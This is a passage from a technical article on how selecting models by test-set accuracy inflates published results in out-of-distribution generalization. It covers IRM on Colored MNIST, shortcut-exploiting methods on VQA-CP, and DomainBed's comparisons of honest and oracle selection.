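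IRM clearly beat ERM on test loss, although it did not quite match the best shape-only predictor. The strongest evidence in IRM's favour is that its advantage on this dataset appears across random settings, so it is not an artefact of comparing one lucky network with an untuned baseline.

Kamath and colleagues then asked which network a researcher would pick without the test environment. They took the network with the lowest training objective, and for IRM they compared the candidates using the full IRMv1 objective with λ fixed at 1,000,000. This rule is more promising than plain accuracy because the penalty is meant to detect reliance on colour, but the network selected this way still did notably worse than the null predictor in the test environment.

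One possible explanation is memorization. A network that has fitted every training image, including those with noisy labels, has almost no loss in either environment and almost no gradient with respect to *w*. It therefore does very well on the IRMv1 objective, even though it still relies on colour for images it hasn't seen. Measuring the objective on held-out images might avoid this, but the ranking of networks would still rely on a penalty that depends on small differences between two environments.

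The rerun therefore supports the claim that IRM with a strong, late penalty often finds a predictor based on shape. But a user without test labels has no dependable way to recognize that predictor among the candidates, so the rerun is also evidence against reading the 66.9% in the 2019 table as the accuracy a user could expect. It does not give the 2019 network's selection gap in points of accuracy, because its results are losses and the original search was separate.

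The random configurations also reflected some prior knowledge. All of them ended training with λ at 100 or more, above the value of about 19 at which the colour rule and the shape rule tie. A researcher who did not know that the penalty had to be strong might have included smaller values too. The IRM results would then have contained more networks that behave like ERM, and selection by validation accuracy would have favoured them.

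### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

The lesson that λ should be large does not carry over even to close relatives of the dataset. Kamath and colleagues showed this with the two-bit version, where shape and colour are each coded as +1 or −1 and the prediction is *w*₁ × shape + *w*₂ × colour. Let *a* be the correlation of shape with the label, which is 1 − 2 × the label noise, and let *b* be the correlation of colour with the label, which changes between environments. Under squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when

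*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*ab* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*.

For the penalty to be zero in two training environments, this must hold for two different values of *b*. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2*w*₁*w*₂*a* = *w*₂. One solution is *w*₂ = 0, which ignores colour as intended. The other is *w*₁ = 1/(2*a*), which gives *w*₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4*a*²) when substituted back. This second solution has zero penalty even though it uses colour. It exists only if *a*² is greater than 1/2, which means label noise below about 14.6% (or, symmetrically, above 85.4%).

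At the 25% noise of Colored MNIST, *a* is 0.5 and the unwanted solution does not exist. At 10% noise, *a* is 0.8, and the solution has *w*₁ = 0.63 and *w*₂ = 0.33. Kamath and colleagues worked through a case with 10% label noise in which colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is now the stronger cue, so all the predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in how confident they are. When colour disagrees 90% of the time in the test environment, the losses are:

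| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.38 |
| Null predictor | 0.50 |

In this case, increasing λ moves the solution steadily away from ERM and towards heavier use of colour. Adding training environments would not help if colour disagreed with the label less than 28% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a Colored MNIST with these probabilities, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. For both algorithms, selecting a network by the training objective gave one about as good as the null predictor.

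A researcher with test labels would immediately see that λ should be large on the original dataset and small on this one. A researcher with only the training data would have to know how noisy the labels are and whether a second solution exists, and the derivation that answers this applies to two-bit data rather than images. The success of a strong penalty on Colored MNIST therefore depended on the 25% noise level as well as on the tuning.

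### The tuned settings in later papers

Later methods reused these settings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx, which replaces the IRM penalty with one on the variance of the losses across training domains. For Colored MNIST, the researchers kept the same hyperparameters as Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7 ± 0.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM. The IRM and ERM results match the 2019 figures, including the standard deviations. The table's caption discloses that some of the results come from tuning on the test set, which the original paper did not disclose.

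Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, did the same with a penalty on differences between domains in the variance of the loss gradients. They kept IRM's network and hyperparameters, including a λ that stays low until step 190 and then jumps. Unlike the V-REx researchers, they retrained the earlier methods, ten times each, so their table is also a check on the 2019 result. The table's last column gives accuracy on test digits without colour.

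| Method | Training environments | Test environment | Greyscale test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, penalty on all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, penalty on the feature layers only | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

IRM's 65.6% is close to the 66.9% of 2019, so the result is reproducible once the settings are known. The greyscale column shows that ERM's network could classify digits by shape, since it was right on 71.0% of the colourless ones, but it relied on colour when colour was present. IRM's network did slightly worse on colourless digits and scored about the same with and without colour. This supports the claim that IRM had largely stopped using colour, however the researchers found its settings.

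The last row shows why a high test score can mislead here. That version of Fishr was 8 points more accurate in the test environment than in training. The label noise is the same everywhere, so a network that ignored colour would score about the same in both. The network had probably learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested in training on some images, which raises accuracy only where the correlation reverses. It ranks first on test accuracy, ahead even of the greyscale network's 73.0% from 2019, but its score depends more on colour than the score of the version with a penalty on all weights.

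Ramé and colleagues point out that all the methods in their table use hyperparameters optimized for IRM. This is a fair defence of the comparison between Fishr and IRM, since those settings should if anything favour IRM. It is less persuasive for the comparison with ERM, because knowing that a strong penalty should start around step 190 helps any method with a penalty, and ERM has none. If that knowledge came from test labels, each method that reuses the settings also inherits part of IRM's selection gap, even if its developers never look at the test environment. Ramé and colleagues put little weight on the experiment, describing the dataset as a proof of concept that is not enough to establish generalization on real data.

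The V-REx paper also compares methods without selecting a single best configuration for each. It uses three harder variants of Colored MNIST, in which the training environments differed in the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour as well as in the reliability of colour. To rule out bad settings as the cause of IRM's poor results, the researchers drew 340 random configurations for each level of imbalance and counted how often each method beat chance (50%). At strong imbalance, IRM never did, while V-REx did in 4.4% of the trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced digits and 2.0% with unbalanced shades.

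This comparison gives both methods the same number of trials and doesn't reward a single lucky success. But counting successes requires test labels, and with success rates this low, a user would depend heavily on them to find a working configuration. If 2% of configurations succeed, checking all 340 against the test environment will almost certainly find one that works, while picking one at random fails 98% of the time. Picking by accuracy on the training environments may do even worse.

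*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* itself calls assuming access to the test environment inappropriate in domain generalization. Its remaining image experiments use DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite, with training-domain validation. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%.

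## Other published results tuned on test data, or silent about tuning

Arjovsky and colleagues' tuning of IRM on Colored MNIST is known because another group worked with their code and published an account. For most other results, the only evidence is the paper and its released code. That evidence is strongest for VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that almost all methods for it had used the test set for model selection. There is less evidence in domain generalization, and much of it consists of papers that give no selection rule.

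### How VQA-CP changes the usual answers

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a list of more than 1,000 candidates. Human annotators write the questions, and their habits leave patterns in the data. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", so a model can often guess correctly without using the image.

VQA-CP ("changing priors") rearranges an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that such guessing fails. Its makers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words and grouped all examples that shared both a type and an answer. They then assigned the groups at random to the training set or the test set, while ensuring that most words in the test questions also appeared in training. The usual answer to a type of question therefore differs between the two sets. Teney and colleagues found that the answer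 distributions in the two sets are roughly inverse, so where "yes" is common in training, "no" tends to be common in the test. The opening words of a question have the same role as colour in Colored MNIST. VQA-CP has no official validation set.

### Three practices that defeat the test

Most methods for VQA-CP relied on knowing how its makers had split the data. Many used a second model, trained to answer from the question alone, to discourage the main model from depending on the question. One used the same question-type annotations that the makers had used to split the data. Teney and colleagues argue that many of these methods would fail, or need considerable rework, if the bias came from somewhere else, such as the images. They also criticize an earlier method of their own, which could use several kinds of grouping but scored highest on the test set when it grouped questions by their opening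 words.

The second practice was oracle selection. Without an official validation set, almost all teams chose hyperparameters or stopping points by test accuracy. Some recognized the problem and cited the missing validation set as their reason. A few teams weakened that justification by holding out part of the training data and reporting that this worked well enough for tuning or early stopping, even though accuracy on the held-out data could not predict test accuracy.

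The two practices reinforce each other. A researcher who has never thought about the inverted answers can still end up with a model that inverts them, because the setting that inverts them most has the highest test accuracy.

Researchers retrained their methods on VQA v2 before checking that they still worked on ordinary data. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that learns to avoid the common training answer therefore has little to avoid there. The retrained model also differs from the one that scored well on VQA-CP, so its score doesn't show whether the original model does badly on questions like those it trained on.

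Teney and colleagues also mention a less visible leak. Two methods used records of where people look in an image, which exist for only some of the training questions. The answers to those questions happen to be distributed more like the test set than like the rest of the training set. As far as they knew, nobody had measured how much this helped.

### Scoring well by guessing

Teney and colleagues built several deliberately useless methods to show how little a high score proved. One draws a random answer according to how often each answer occurred in training for that type of question. A second does the same with the frequencies inverted, so that rare training answers become likely. A third gives the second-ranked answer of an ordinary trained model.

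They also tried a more conventional method, the random-image regularizer, which pairs the training questions with images from other questions and penalizes the model for still giving the correct answer a high probability. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes the strongest published result for comparison. "Held-out" refers to 8,000 training examples that the researchers set aside, and "other" refers to questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

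| Method | Held-out, all | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Random answers | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 32.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Favourite answer discarded | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
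| Random-image regularizer, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |
| Learned-Mixin+H (published) | – | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 56.4 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions without using the image or anything past the first few words of the question. The scores in the table imply that these questions make up about 44% of the test set. A simple classifier can identify the answer type for more than 99% of questions. A researcher could therefore use inverted guessing on the yes/no and number questions, and use the published method that scored best on "other" questions (47.2%) for the rest. The combined system would score about 58%, six points above the best published result.

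The regularizer with λ = 12 gained 16.6 points over ordinary training, but accuracy on the held-out training questions fell by 10.5 points. When each question type is weighted by its share of the test set, yes/no and number questions account for about 16.4 of the points gained and the other questions for about 0.1. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss was only 2.7 points, so the usual check showed only about a quarter of the drop on the held-out training questions.

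Among the three versions with λ at 0 (ordinary training), 5 and 12, held-out accuracy is highest at λ = 0 and lowest at λ = 12, while the order is reversed for test accuracy. A researcher selecting on held-out accuracy would therefore have kept ordinary training. In their own experiments, Teney and colleagues followed what they call the flawed common practice and reported each trained model at its best epoch (pass through the data) on the test set. The 38.8% for ordinary training is therefore also an oracle score, so the selection gap among these three versions is at least 16.6 points.

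Random guesses can beat a trained model on some questions, so a network may score best on the test set before or early in training. Picking the epoch by test accuracy could then favour a network that has barely learned the task.

None of this measures how much test-set selection added to the published methods' scores, because Teney and colleagues took those scores from the original papers and did not rerun the methods with models selected without the test set. Their baselines show that the benchmark heavily rewarded inversion and that the usual checks would miss it, but not that any particular published method worked only by inversion. Some of these methods also beat ordinary training on "other" questions, where inversion helps much less.

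### Guidelines for using the benchmark

Teney and colleagues recommend that researchers who continue to use VQA-CP evaluate the same model on both the test set and 8,000 held-out training examples, and concentrate on "other" questions, which are harder to game. They also recommend tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, checking that a regularizer's effect grows with its weight, and averaging small improvements over several random seeds. They advise makers of new benchmarks to provide several splits, ranging from no shift to an extreme one and covering different kinds of shortcut, so that knowing how one split works is less useful.

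Following the advice exposes a lopsided result but does not provide a way to choose λ. On "other" questions alone, the regularizer raises test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% at λ = 4, while held-out accuracy falls from 59.1% to 56.9%, so a researcher validating on the held-out examples would still choose λ = 0. The test gain is small but fairly stable, since any λ from 2 to 6 gives about 47.8%. A researcher with an independent reason to use a moderate penalty would get nearly all of the gain without test labels. This would be much harder on Colored MNIST, where both the penalty and its timing had to be right.

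### Missing selection rules before 2020

On VQA-CP, the structure of the dataset made test-set selection easy to suspect, and several papers admitted it. Papers on domain generalization from the same period are harder to judge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed about a hundred articles from a decade of research and collected the published scores of more than thirty algorithms. They found that some papers left out how hyperparameters were chosen, and others used heuristics whose behaviour nobody had studied. They did not count either group, and their table of earlier scores lists the accuracy in each domain without the selection rule used.

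An appendix to *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) comes closest to an audit of a single benchmark. The benchmark, PACS, contains about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train on three styles and test on the fourth. The appendix compares how three earlier methods did this. JiGen set aside 10% of the training data for validation but did not use the official split. MASF and MetaReg used no validation split. The methods also differed in whether they used data augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training images.

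PACS is small and its styles differ widely, so scores are sensitive to the learning rate and its schedule, and comparisons across implementations are useless, according to the appendix. When the researchers ran three methods in JiGen's code, ERM averaged 79.1%, JiGen 80.4% and their own method 80.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected PACS scores ranging from 69.2% to 84.5%. Part of that range comes from the different networks that teams used, but a gain of one or two points is small beside it.

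A missing validation split raises suspicion of test tuning, but it is not evidence of it. A team might have copied its settings from an earlier paper, fixed them in advance and reported the final checkpoint, or chosen among settings by training loss. It might also have looked at the test style, though the appendix contains no such accusation. Some teams of the period described other honest rules. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, one team proposed tuning on all the domains of a separate dataset, and another chose models by the value of the training objective.

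A reader also cannot detect tuning by comparing an old score with a careful rerun. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM, selected with training-domain validation, reached 85.7% on PACS, above the 84.5% of the best earlier method. They used strong data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work. If test tuning had inflated some of the older scores by two points, the gains from the augmentation and larger network would have hidden it.

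Three later papers describe the problem in general terms. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* notes that researchers before DomainBed may have selected models using test data. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) calls the use of target knowledge to choose hyperparameters a common problem that can make comparisons unfair. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, write that the lack of target labels "often leads to oracle-based validation", and they call tuning on the test set malpractice. These researchers know the field well, and their agreement makes it likely that the practice was not rare. But none of the three papers gives a figure, so "common" and "often" could mean a tenth of papers or most of them.

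### What released code can prove

Released code can be better evidence of how a model was selected than the paper's description. A script that measures test accuracy after every epoch and reports the maximum as the result would leave little doubt that runs of that script used oracle selection. No published audit seems to have checked for this pattern in the released code of methods evaluated on PACS or similar datasets.

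Such an audit would run into ambiguous cases, because recording test accuracy during training is normal and harmless. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025), for example, trained for 5,000 steps, logged validation and test accuracy every 200 steps, and reported the test accuracy of the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Someone with the same log could report the highest test accuracy instead by changing a line or two, and the training code would look the same. Released code also often contains only the final settings, without the search that produced them.

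Even a clear case of tuning on test data would show only that it happened, not how many points it added. Measuring the gain requires retraining the candidate models, or having the original logs, and scoring the model that would have been chosen without test data.

Researchers who openly select on test data sometimes try to show that the result holds elsewhere. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) trained many deliberately different models on the photographs, cartoons and sketches in PACS and picked the one that did best on the art images. It also found a substantial improvement with that model on pictures of horses and people from VLCS, a collection of four photographic datasets, and concluded that the result was not merely "overfitting to the test set". The check rules out luck on particular art images as the whole explanation and suggests that the chosen model is better in more than one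 domain, but it does not remove the information effect from the PACS score.

### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no audit from 2025 or 2026 that counts how many papers on out-of-distribution generalization state their selection rule, so we don't know whether disclosure has improved. Recent papers that state one are easy to find, but they are poor evidence of a trend because a search for statements about model selection will miss the papers that have none. A random sample would be more informative, and 100 papers would be enough to estimate the share that state a rule to within about 10 percentage points.

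Papers that disclose tuning on test data vary in how fully they describe it. In its appendix, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) names test-domain validation as its selection rule and compares it to consulting an oracle. The appendix also describes early stopping by validation accuracy on the training domains, and both a random search of 20 trials and a grid search. It is clear that the researchers used test-domain labels to choose hyperparameters, but not exactly how many configurations they compared with those labels.

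*Moment Alignment* (2025) describes both training-domain and test-domain selection and defends the second as more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on some target data. That is probably true of many hospitals and companies. But a practitioner with labelled target data could also train on it, so the argument applies to a different problem from domain generalization, with different baselines. The researchers also tried only 5 hyperparameter settings per algorithm, not the 20 that DomainBed recommends. They call the comparison fair because the limit applied to every algorithm, but oracle selection still favours methods whose scores vary more.

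*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports, for the same training runs, both the checkpoint chosen by validation on the training domains and the one with the highest target accuracy, so readers can calculate the selection gap for checkpoints.

A paper's stated selection rule covers only the experiments that its researchers ran themselves. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* takes many of its comparison scores from earlier publications, so readers cannot tell from its training-domain rule how those methods were tuned. Even under a rule that does not use test data, researchers who use DomainBed can narrow the range of hyperparameters beforehand, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out, and may do so knowing which values worked on the test domain.

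A model-selection rule can also carry information from the test domain if its developers kept adjusting it until it picked good models on familiar benchmarks. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) therefore separates choosing a configuration from developing the rule that chooses it. Its researchers planned to develop a rule on benchmarks with complete results, then test it on datasets they had not used. An earlier criterion of theirs and a reweighted version of it had not consistently improved results on PACS and a collection of product reviews.

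## The same algorithms under honest and oracle selection

To measure how much model selection adds to a method's score, researchers have to choose twice from the same pool of trained models, once with test labels and once without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this for nine algorithms on seven datasets, using DomainBed, their software for comparing domain generalization methods under equal conditions. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by a wide margin under oracle selection but did no better than ERM under training-domain validation. On the other six datasets, oracle selection helped ERM more than IRM on average.

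### How DomainBed works

All seven datasets are image classification tasks.

| Dataset | Images | Domains | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 3 | How colour relates to the label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 6 | Angle of the digit, from 0° to 75° |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 4 | Collection the photograph came from |
| PACS | 9,991 | 4 | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
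| Office-Home | 15,588 | 4 | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 4 | Location of the camera trap that photographed the animal |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 6 | Photographs and five kinds of drawing, painting or graphic |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST differs from the other datasets because its domains change how an image relates to its label. In the others, the domains change how the images look and probably don't affect which label is correct.

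Each domain served once as the test domain while the algorithms trained on the other domains in its dataset, giving 31 test domains across the seven datasets. For every algorithm and test domain, the researchers drew 20 random hyperparameter configurations and trained a network with each. For IRM, the search included the penalty weight λ, from 0.1 to 100,000, and the number of warm-up steps before the penalty applies in full, from 1 to 10,000. The researchers used a small network for the two MNIST datasets and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for the other five.

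They then applied all three selection rules to each pool of 20 configurations. Training-domain validation chooses a configuration using the 20% held back from each training domain, and oracle selection uses the 20% held back from the test domain. The reported accuracy under both rules comes from the other 80% of the test domain, so the gap between the two scores measures the information effect, apart from chance.

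These two rules can share the same 16,740 trained networks (31 test domains × 9 algorithms × 20 configurations × 3 repetitions). Leave-one-domain-out validation needs extra networks, each trained with one more domain held out, and the whole study used 45,900 networks.

Each of the three repetitions used new data splits, starting weights and random configurations. The published standard errors therefore include variation from the random search, unlike the error bars in the 2019 IRM paper.

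### Splitting IRM's lead on Colored MNIST

The July 2020 preprint gives these accuracies for Colored MNIST, in percent with standard errors.

| | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 70.2 ± 0.2 | 18.4 |
| ERM | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 6.5 |
| IRM minus ERM | −0.2 | 11.7 | 11.9 |

IRM leads by 11.7 points when both methods use oracle selection, but trails by 0.2 points, which is within the noise, when both use training-domain validation. A reader who saw only the oracle results would wrongly credit the whole lead to the IRM penalty. Switching from validation to oracle selection raises IRM's score by 18.4 points and the other method's by 6.5. That 11.9-point difference accounts for the whole oracle lead and offsets the small deficit under validation. Its standard error is roughly 0.4 points if the four scores vary independently,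 so chance can't explain it.

Comparing IRM under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation would give IRM a lead of 18.2 points. This equals IRM's gain from oracle selection minus the 0.2 points by which it trails ERM when both use training-domain validation. That lead would be 6.5 points larger than when both use oracle selection, because selecting on test labels improves ERM too.

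Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran the experiments for the version they published at ICLR in 2021, this time with fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. The results differ by a few points but follow the same pattern.

| Colored MNIST | Preprint, July 2020 | ICLR 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, honest to oracle | 52.0 to 58.5 | 51.5 to 57.8 |
| IRM, honest to oracle | 51.8 to 70.2 | 52.0 to 67.7 |
| IRM's lead, honest selection | −0.2 | 0.5 |
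| IRM's lead, oracle selection | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| Difference of gaps | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Oracle IRM minus honest ERM | 18.2 | 16.2 |

V-REx, which the preprint did not include, behaves like IRM in the later version. It scores 51.8% under training-domain validation and 67.0% under oracle selection, a gap of 15.2 points. Both methods need a strong penalty on this dataset, and both lose their advantage when researchers must set that penalty without test labels.

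### Three test domains in one average

The DomainBed scores are not directly comparable with the 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM in the 2019 paper. Arjovsky and colleagues tested only on the environment in which colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, whereas DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn and averages the scores. The preprint also gives the results for each environment.

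| Method and selection rule | Colour disagrees 10% | Colour disagrees 20% | Colour disagrees 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM, oracle | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
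| IRM, leave-one-domain-out | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |

Every method does well on the first two test domains under training-domain validation. When either is the test domain, the training data include the 90% environment, which cancels the usual link between colour and label. Colour then agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so a network gains little from using it and learns the shape of the digit. The resulting accuracy of about 73% is close to the 75% ceiling set by label noise, and oracle selection does not improve it.

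Almost all of the difference between IRM's and ERM's average gains from test-label selection therefore arises in the third test domain, where the training data are the same as in the 2019 experiment. There, selecting with test labels raises IRM's accuracy from 10.1% to 65.2%, a gain of 55.1 points, compared with 20.0 points for ERM. Averaged over the three domains, this 35.1-point difference contributes 11.7 points, and the other two domains contribute about 0.2.

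IRM's 65.2% is close to the 66.9% of 2019, although the network and the search were different. The same search with validation on the training domains would have selected a model with 10.1% accuracy, which is what following colour gives. DomainBed's search makes this outcome likely. The penalty outweighs the benefit of using colour only when λ is above about 19, and about 38% of random draws from the DomainBed range fall below that. Roughly seven or eight of the 20 IRM configurations should therefore behave much like ERM, and these have the best training-domain validation accuracy because they use colour.

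Oracle selection can also pick a model that scores higher only because it has learned less. On a task with two balanced classes, a network that gives every image the same answer scores about 50%, which is 40 points better than a network that follows colour in the reversed domain. MMD, another algorithm in DomainBed, trains the network to produce similar features in all domains. Under oracle selection it scored 50.2 ± 0.3% in the reversed domain, about the same as a network that learned nothing. Its average on Colored MNIST rose from 51.8% to 63.4%, the second-highest oracle score of the nine algorithms. Learning less doesn't explain IRM's 65.2%, which is well above 50%, and Ramé and colleagues' test on greyscale digits suggests that IRM networks do use shape.

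The same effect probably explains the odd leave-one-domain-out scores. When the first domain is the test domain, colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other. A network that learns to follow colour in the first of these is right on 10% of images in the second, and a network that learns the reversed colour rule in the second is right on 20% in the first. The average is 15%, while a network that has learned nothing gets 50%. Leave-one-domain-out selection therefore favours settings under which training fails. Retraining on both environments with such settings should give about 50%, and five of the nine algorithms did score between 49% and 51% on that test domain.

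With training-domain validation as the honest rule, the selection gap is 6.5 points for ERM and 18.4 for IRM. With leave-one-domain-out, the gaps grow to 24.3 and 33.9 points. The difference between the two algorithms' gaps changes much less, from 11.9 to 9.6 points.

### The other six datasets

The other six datasets do not show the same pattern as Colored MNIST. The preprint's figures for ERM and IRM follow, with training-domain validation as the honest selection rule.

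| Dataset | ERM honest | ERM oracle | ERM gap | IRM honest | IRM oracle | IRM gap | IRM gap minus ERM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 70.2 | 18.4 | 11.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.8 | 0.4 | 78.1 | 77.1 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.1 | 1.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.1 | −0.4 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
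| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 52.7 | 5.5 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.6 | 0.4 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Oracle selection adds about 1.2 points to ERM and about 0.5 to IRM, averaged over the last six datasets. Of the nine algorithms, IRM has the largest gap between oracle and honest selection on Colored MNIST and the smallest average gap on the other datasets. Oracle selection therefore doesn't always favor the method with more hyperparameters. On Terra Incognita, IRM leads ERM by 0.7 points under honest selection but trails it by 1.8 under oracle selection.

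A single dataset, Colored MNIST, can nevertheless decide the overall ranking. Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM beats IRM by 1.0 point under training-domain validation, but IRM beats ERM by 0.3 under oracle selection and moves from eighth of nine algorithms to second. Without Colored MNIST, ERM would beat IRM under both rules, by 1.1 points with training-domain validation and 1.8 with oracle selection.

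In the ICLR version, IRM's DomainNet score under oracle selection fell to 28.0 ± 5.1%, from 36.0 ± 1.6% in the preprint, and its seven-dataset average tied for last among fourteen algorithms. On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, IRM's oracle scores averaged 0.85 points below its honest scores, while ERM's averaged 1.4 points above. ERM therefore gains more than IRM from oracle selection outside Colored MNIST in both versions, but the size of the gap between IRM's oracle and honest scores depends heavily on a few unstable runs.

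#### Why some gaps are negative

Oracle selection gives lower accuracy than training-domain validation in nine of the preprint's 63 comparisons (nine algorithms on seven datasets), although using test labels should not produce a worse model. IRM's accuracy on VLCS drops from 78.1% to 77.1%, and nearly all of the drop comes from one test domain, photographs from the SUN09 collection, where accuracy is 72.9 ± 0.5% with training-domain validation and 69.7 ± 0.5% with oracle selection.

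One cause is the small sample that the oracle uses. VLCS has 10,729 images in four domains, so the part of an average test domain used for selection contains about 540. A model that is right on 77% of such images has a measured accuracy with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the best few of the 20 configurations differ by less than that, chance often determines which one is selected, and an advantage due to chance doesn't carry over to the other images used to compute the reported accuracy. Training-domain validation uses about three times as many images on VLCS, so it can select a better model if accuracy in the training domains is a good guide to accuracy in the test domain.

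The other cause is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let the oracle compare only the final checkpoint of each configuration, so it cannot stop a run early when test accuracy peaks. They note that oracle results can be optimistic, but that restrictions like this can also make them pessimistic.

Neither cause explains why IRM's gap on VLCS was also negative in the ICLR version, at −1.6 points. Two reruns are too few to tell a stable effect from chance. On Office-Home, ERM's gap of −0.4 points is smaller than the standard error of either score. Readers should treat gaps of a point or less, in either direction, as zero unless the paper reports errors small enough to distinguish them from noise.

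#### Where the oracle helps everyone

On Terra Incognita, the gap is between 3.0 and 6.3 points for all nine algorithms. Camera traps are fixed, so each location has its own background and lighting, and validating on familiar locations does not identify the configuration that does best at a new one. For ERM, oracle selection raised accuracy from 50.8% to 59.9% at one location but only from 57.9% to 58.9% at another, so the gap depends strongly on the test domain even within one dataset.

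ERM has no penalty to tune, so its large 5.5-point gap on this dataset comes from ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size and strength of regularization. Oracle selection raises every algorithm's score by a similar amount, so it changes the comparison between algorithms less than it changes the scores. A paper that used it to compare a new method with ERM on Terra Incognita might report a roughly correct lead but accuracies about five points too high.

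### What a large gap means

Researchers disagree about how to interpret IRM's gap on Colored MNIST. Li and colleagues attribute it to a failure of honest validation, which favours models that rely on colour on this dataset. In plots of their IRM, V-REx and CORAL runs, some checkpoints have high validation accuracy and poor test accuracy.

If that is right, a better selection rule that still uses no test data should recover much of the gap, and Li and colleagues built one. Their rule rebalances the validation set in two steps:

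1. They train a network to guess which domain an image came from, given the image and its label. In Colored MNIST, shape has the same relation to the label in every domain and so can't help. The network has to pick up colour, because how often colour agrees with the label is the only thing that differs.
2. For each validation image, they look for the image with the most similar colour representation but a different label, and add the pair to the validation set. A red digit with label 1 thus comes with a red digit with label 0.

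On the balanced set, a network that follows colour should be right about half the time, and one that follows shape about 75% of the time. Researchers can apply the same matching to the training data. The table gives average accuracy over the three test domains of Colored MNIST. The last column gives DomainBed's oracle results from the ICLR version, whose honest scores match the first column.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training | Oracle |
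|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 57.8 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 67.7 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 59.2 | 70.7 | 58.6 |
| C-DANN | 51.7 | 63.8 | 69.1 | 59.5 |

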